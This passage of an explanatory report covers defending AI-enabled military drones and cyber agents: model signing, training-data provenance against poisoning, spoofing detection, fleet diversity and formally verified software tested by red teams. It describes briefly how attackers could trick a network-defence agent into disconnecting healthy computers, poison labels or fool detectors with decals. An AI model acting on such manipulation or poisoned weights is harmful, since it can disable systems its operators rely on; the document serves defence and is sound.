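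Containing an intruder also requires detecting them. The Army wants AI agents to watch its network sensors and respond to attacks automatically, but one official worried that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed (Harper, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). If an agent can disconnect hacked computers, an attacker could trick it into disconnecting healthy ones.

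A related design keeps the AI away from the controls that could destroy the aircraft. The notional drone's model could suggest a heading, while a much simpler program checks that the new course stays above a minimum height and inside the permitted area before passing it to the autopilot. This limits the physical damage from a hacked or mistaken model. It doesn't correct a report that misidentifies a tank as a truck, and a false satellite position can make the boundary check fail. The separation may need a second processor, which adds weight and uses power. Cautious limits will also sometimes block a manoeuvre that would have saved the drone.

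### Signing models and tracing data

A developer signs a model by running its file through a calculation that produces a short fingerprint, then encoding the fingerprint with a secret key. The drone repeats the calculation and checks the result with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since then, the fingerprints won't match and the drone can refuse to load the file.

A digital signature protects a model from tampering on its way to the drone, but not from poisoning that happened before the developer signed it. An attacker could also send an old signed version with a known flaw, so the drone should refuse any version older than the one it has. However, this rule also gets in the way if the new version turns out to be bad and the operators want to go back. Checking the signature on a 50-megabyte model takes a modern processor about a second or less. Most of the effort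 goes into guarding the signing key, because someone who steals it can sign a harmful model for every drone in the fleet.

Records of where training data came from help protect against tampering with that data. The owner could record which drone took each clip, who handled it and who labelled it, and sign the records so that any later change can be detected. If a labelling contractor turns out to be dishonest, engineers can find and remove everything that contractor handled, then retrain the system.

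The records would not by themselves expose the contractor. They also can't help with genuine footage of decoys, because the records for that footage would be accurate. Having two people from different companies label each picture would catch more bad labels but roughly double the cost of labelling. Storing the records costs little, since a few hundred bytes of history take up far less space than a video clip. Retraining after bad data is found may take days, during which the owner has to keep using the suspect model or go without one.

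### Checking signals and sensors

Military satellite navigation receivers can use encrypted signals, which stop simple spoofing but not jamming or delayed rebroadcasts. Europe's Galileo system gives civilians weaker protection by adding proof of origin to its navigation data. The proof arrives about half a minute after the data, so a receiver that requires it has to wait.

Military receivers also cost more, and governments restrict who can have them. Their owners have to load and protect secret keys, which is awkward for a cheap drone likely to crash in enemy territory. An antenna that cancels jamming solves a different problem, and it adds several elements and a processor to the aircraft.

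Comparing different kinds of sensor can expose a false signal, but the designer has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. In the earlier navigation example, the satellite and inertial positions typically differ by about 30 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the drone sounds an alarm at 90 metres, three times the typical difference, about 0.27 per cent of comparisons will trigger it even when the signals are genuine. At one independent comparison a second, a five-hour flight would produce about 49 false alarms from 18,000 comparisons.

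Raising the threshold to 150 metres cuts false alarms to about one in 100 flights, but it lets a spoofer shift the drone's satellite position 60 metres further without triggering the alarm. Better inertial sensors would allow a tighter threshold but cost more. A thermal camera or second processor would help in other ways, but each adds weight and drains the battery. This is a small burden for a bomber, but a three-metre drone might lose half an hour of flying time.

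### Keeping the whole fleet from failing at once

An owner can reduce common-cause failure by giving different drones different models, trained on different data. A pattern that hides a tank from one model may then fail against another. This protection is only partial because models that do the same job often make the same mistakes. In the tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the decals partly worked on models they weren't designed for.

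Using different software across a fleet can also make some missions more likely to fail. If 100 drones all run the same software, and it has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that disables every drone using it, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole fleet. If half the drones use a second version with its own independent 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance of losing all 100 falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance of losing at least 50 rises to 9.75 per cent. A mission that needs 40 drones is then much less likely to fail, while one that needs 80 is almost twice as likely to fail.

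An owner who uses two versions of a system has to train, test and patch both, and an attacker has two sets of suppliers to try to compromise. The extra cost may be reasonable for a large fleet, but it probably isn't for a battalion with six drones and one technician.

Soldiers can also practise working without the AI. A headquarters might switch off its decision-support system for a day and track the battle from radio reports and a paper map. Staff who have done this can carry on if the system fails, and they are more likely to notice when its answers look wrong. They will be slower, though, and their practice doesn't help a drone that has already lost contact. If 200 people practise one day each quarter, that takes 800 working days a year from other training. Commanders may be reluctant to give up that time until they have had a failure.

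### Proving that software has no exploitable bugs

All these defences run on software that may itself have flaws. Testing can find some of these flaws, but even a simple input has too many possible values to try every one. A twenty-character name with 256 possible values for each character can take about 10⁴⁸ forms.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program. Programmers state a property precisely, for instance that the program never writes a name outside the memory set aside for it. They then show, step by step, that every instruction preserves this property. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms each step. Computer scientists call this approach formal methods.

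DARPA tested the security of real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team first examined an ordinary hobby quadcopter. The team connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The HACMS researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved three properties of the new system:

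- It is memory safe, which rules out attacks like the overlong name.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks proof of who sent it.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

The second property is relevant to RF-enabled cyberattacks because many of them depend on software mishandling a malformed message. The third property applies only after a message arrives, and Fisher and colleagues note that jamming can stop it from arriving.

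The red team had six weeks with the new quadcopter, its source code and its design documents, and failed to break in by radio. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. A tampered chip from a supplier could therefore defeat the software even if all the proofs were valid. The added security also required a slightly more powerful processor, and at the end of this phase the quadcopter had only about 80 per cent of its original ability to follow a route by GPS.

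The researchers next worked on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Boeing's engineers had expected it to resist hackers, but according to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team quickly reached the flight-control computer. After the researchers rebuilt parts of the software, the red team failed to get in. DARPA then gave the attackers control of the camera software to see whether they could reach other systems from there.

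Attackers with control of the helicopter's camera software couldn't disrupt its flight. When the test was repeated in the air with two pilots on board, the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. The camera software ran in its own partition, a section of the computer that could exchange data with others only in approved ways. This is the most encouraging result for the notional drone, because its vehicle detector could run in such a partition too. An attacker who took over the detector could falsify its reports but couldn't directly control the rudder.

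DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, but the agency is promoting its own work, and few attackers have had a strong reason to try. The six-week tests are therefore better evidence than the years without an incident. However, they don't show that the method works for every aircraft, because the researchers could choose what to rebuild.

Few weapons programmes adopted the tools. In *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, Albon (2025) reports that Kathleen Fisher, by then a senior DARPA official, blamed a "learned helplessness" about software flaws in the Pentagon. The labour required is probably a larger part of the explanation. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of seL4, a small operating-system core that Fisher and colleagues describe as fully verified, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The core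 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, 80,000 lines would take at least 160 person-years. The quadcopter team avoided that much work partly by writing its code in a special language that rules out memory errors, and by proving fewer things about it.

Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) that formally verified code was still too expensive for most production software, but that language models could speed up verification.

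When a language model writes a proof, a checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. People still have to read the statement it proves. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error might cover only inputs up to a set size and a program that does one thing at a time. A drone that runs several tasks at once and receives larger inputs would need a further proof.

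Proofs that take less work to maintain could make it easier to update weapons that share libraries with civilian software. A proof used to be a reason to avoid updating a program, because engineers might have to spend months repairing the proof after each change. If AI can repair it in hours, a weapons programme could install a security patch sooner and still know that the proved properties hold. The programme would have to test everything the proof doesn't cover.

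### Why a proof can't vouch for a model's judgement

To prove that a program is correct, someone has to define exactly what "correct" means. That is easy for a rule like "never write outside this memory", but nobody can write an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a tank, so engineers train a model instead.

Engineers can prove that the software multiplies the model's weights in the right order. If an attacker has poisoned those weights, the proof will still hold, but the software will give the wrong answer.

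Researchers can also prove something narrower about the model itself. For a particular image x, they can sometimes show that

f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ e,

so no change of size e or smaller will alter the answer. This rules out a whole class of evasion attacks on that image, including ones nobody has thought of. But a decal on a tank's roof usually changes some pixels by far more than e, and the next frame is a different image that needs its own proof. If the model already mistakes the tank in x for a truck, the proof guarantees only that it will keep making the same mistake.

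These calculations also become very demanding for large models. A drone's owner can therefore get strong guarantees for the software around the detector, but for the detector itself they still depend on tests, other sensors and limits on what its outputs can trigger.

### Which rules are binding

Several existing rules require parts of this work. Directive 3000.09 requires Pentagon offices to test autonomous weapons against realistic countermeasures, though the department issued the directive and can change it. Congress has more lasting power over the test office. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the test office to do its job.

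The letter's signatories say GAO's audit shows that the Pentagon isn't meeting this requirement. They have also asked what analysis supported the 2025 cuts. A separate law requires an unclassified version of the office's annual report, but the reports were missing from its website in the summer of 2026.

The law also does not explicitly require the office to oversee the Pentagon's fast-track route for prototypes and early equipment. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using that route. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some realistic tests. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should cover it.

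In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for responsible military AI, including that systems should be reliable and tested for security throughout their use. These are political commitments, and each member still decides what its own forces buy and how they test it. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

A manufacturer's most important requirements are often those in its contract. An armed force could require the manufacturer to digitally sign every model, keep records of its training data, and let a red team attack the finished drone through its code, radio and sensors together. It could also withhold payment until the manufacturer fixes the flaws the team finds.
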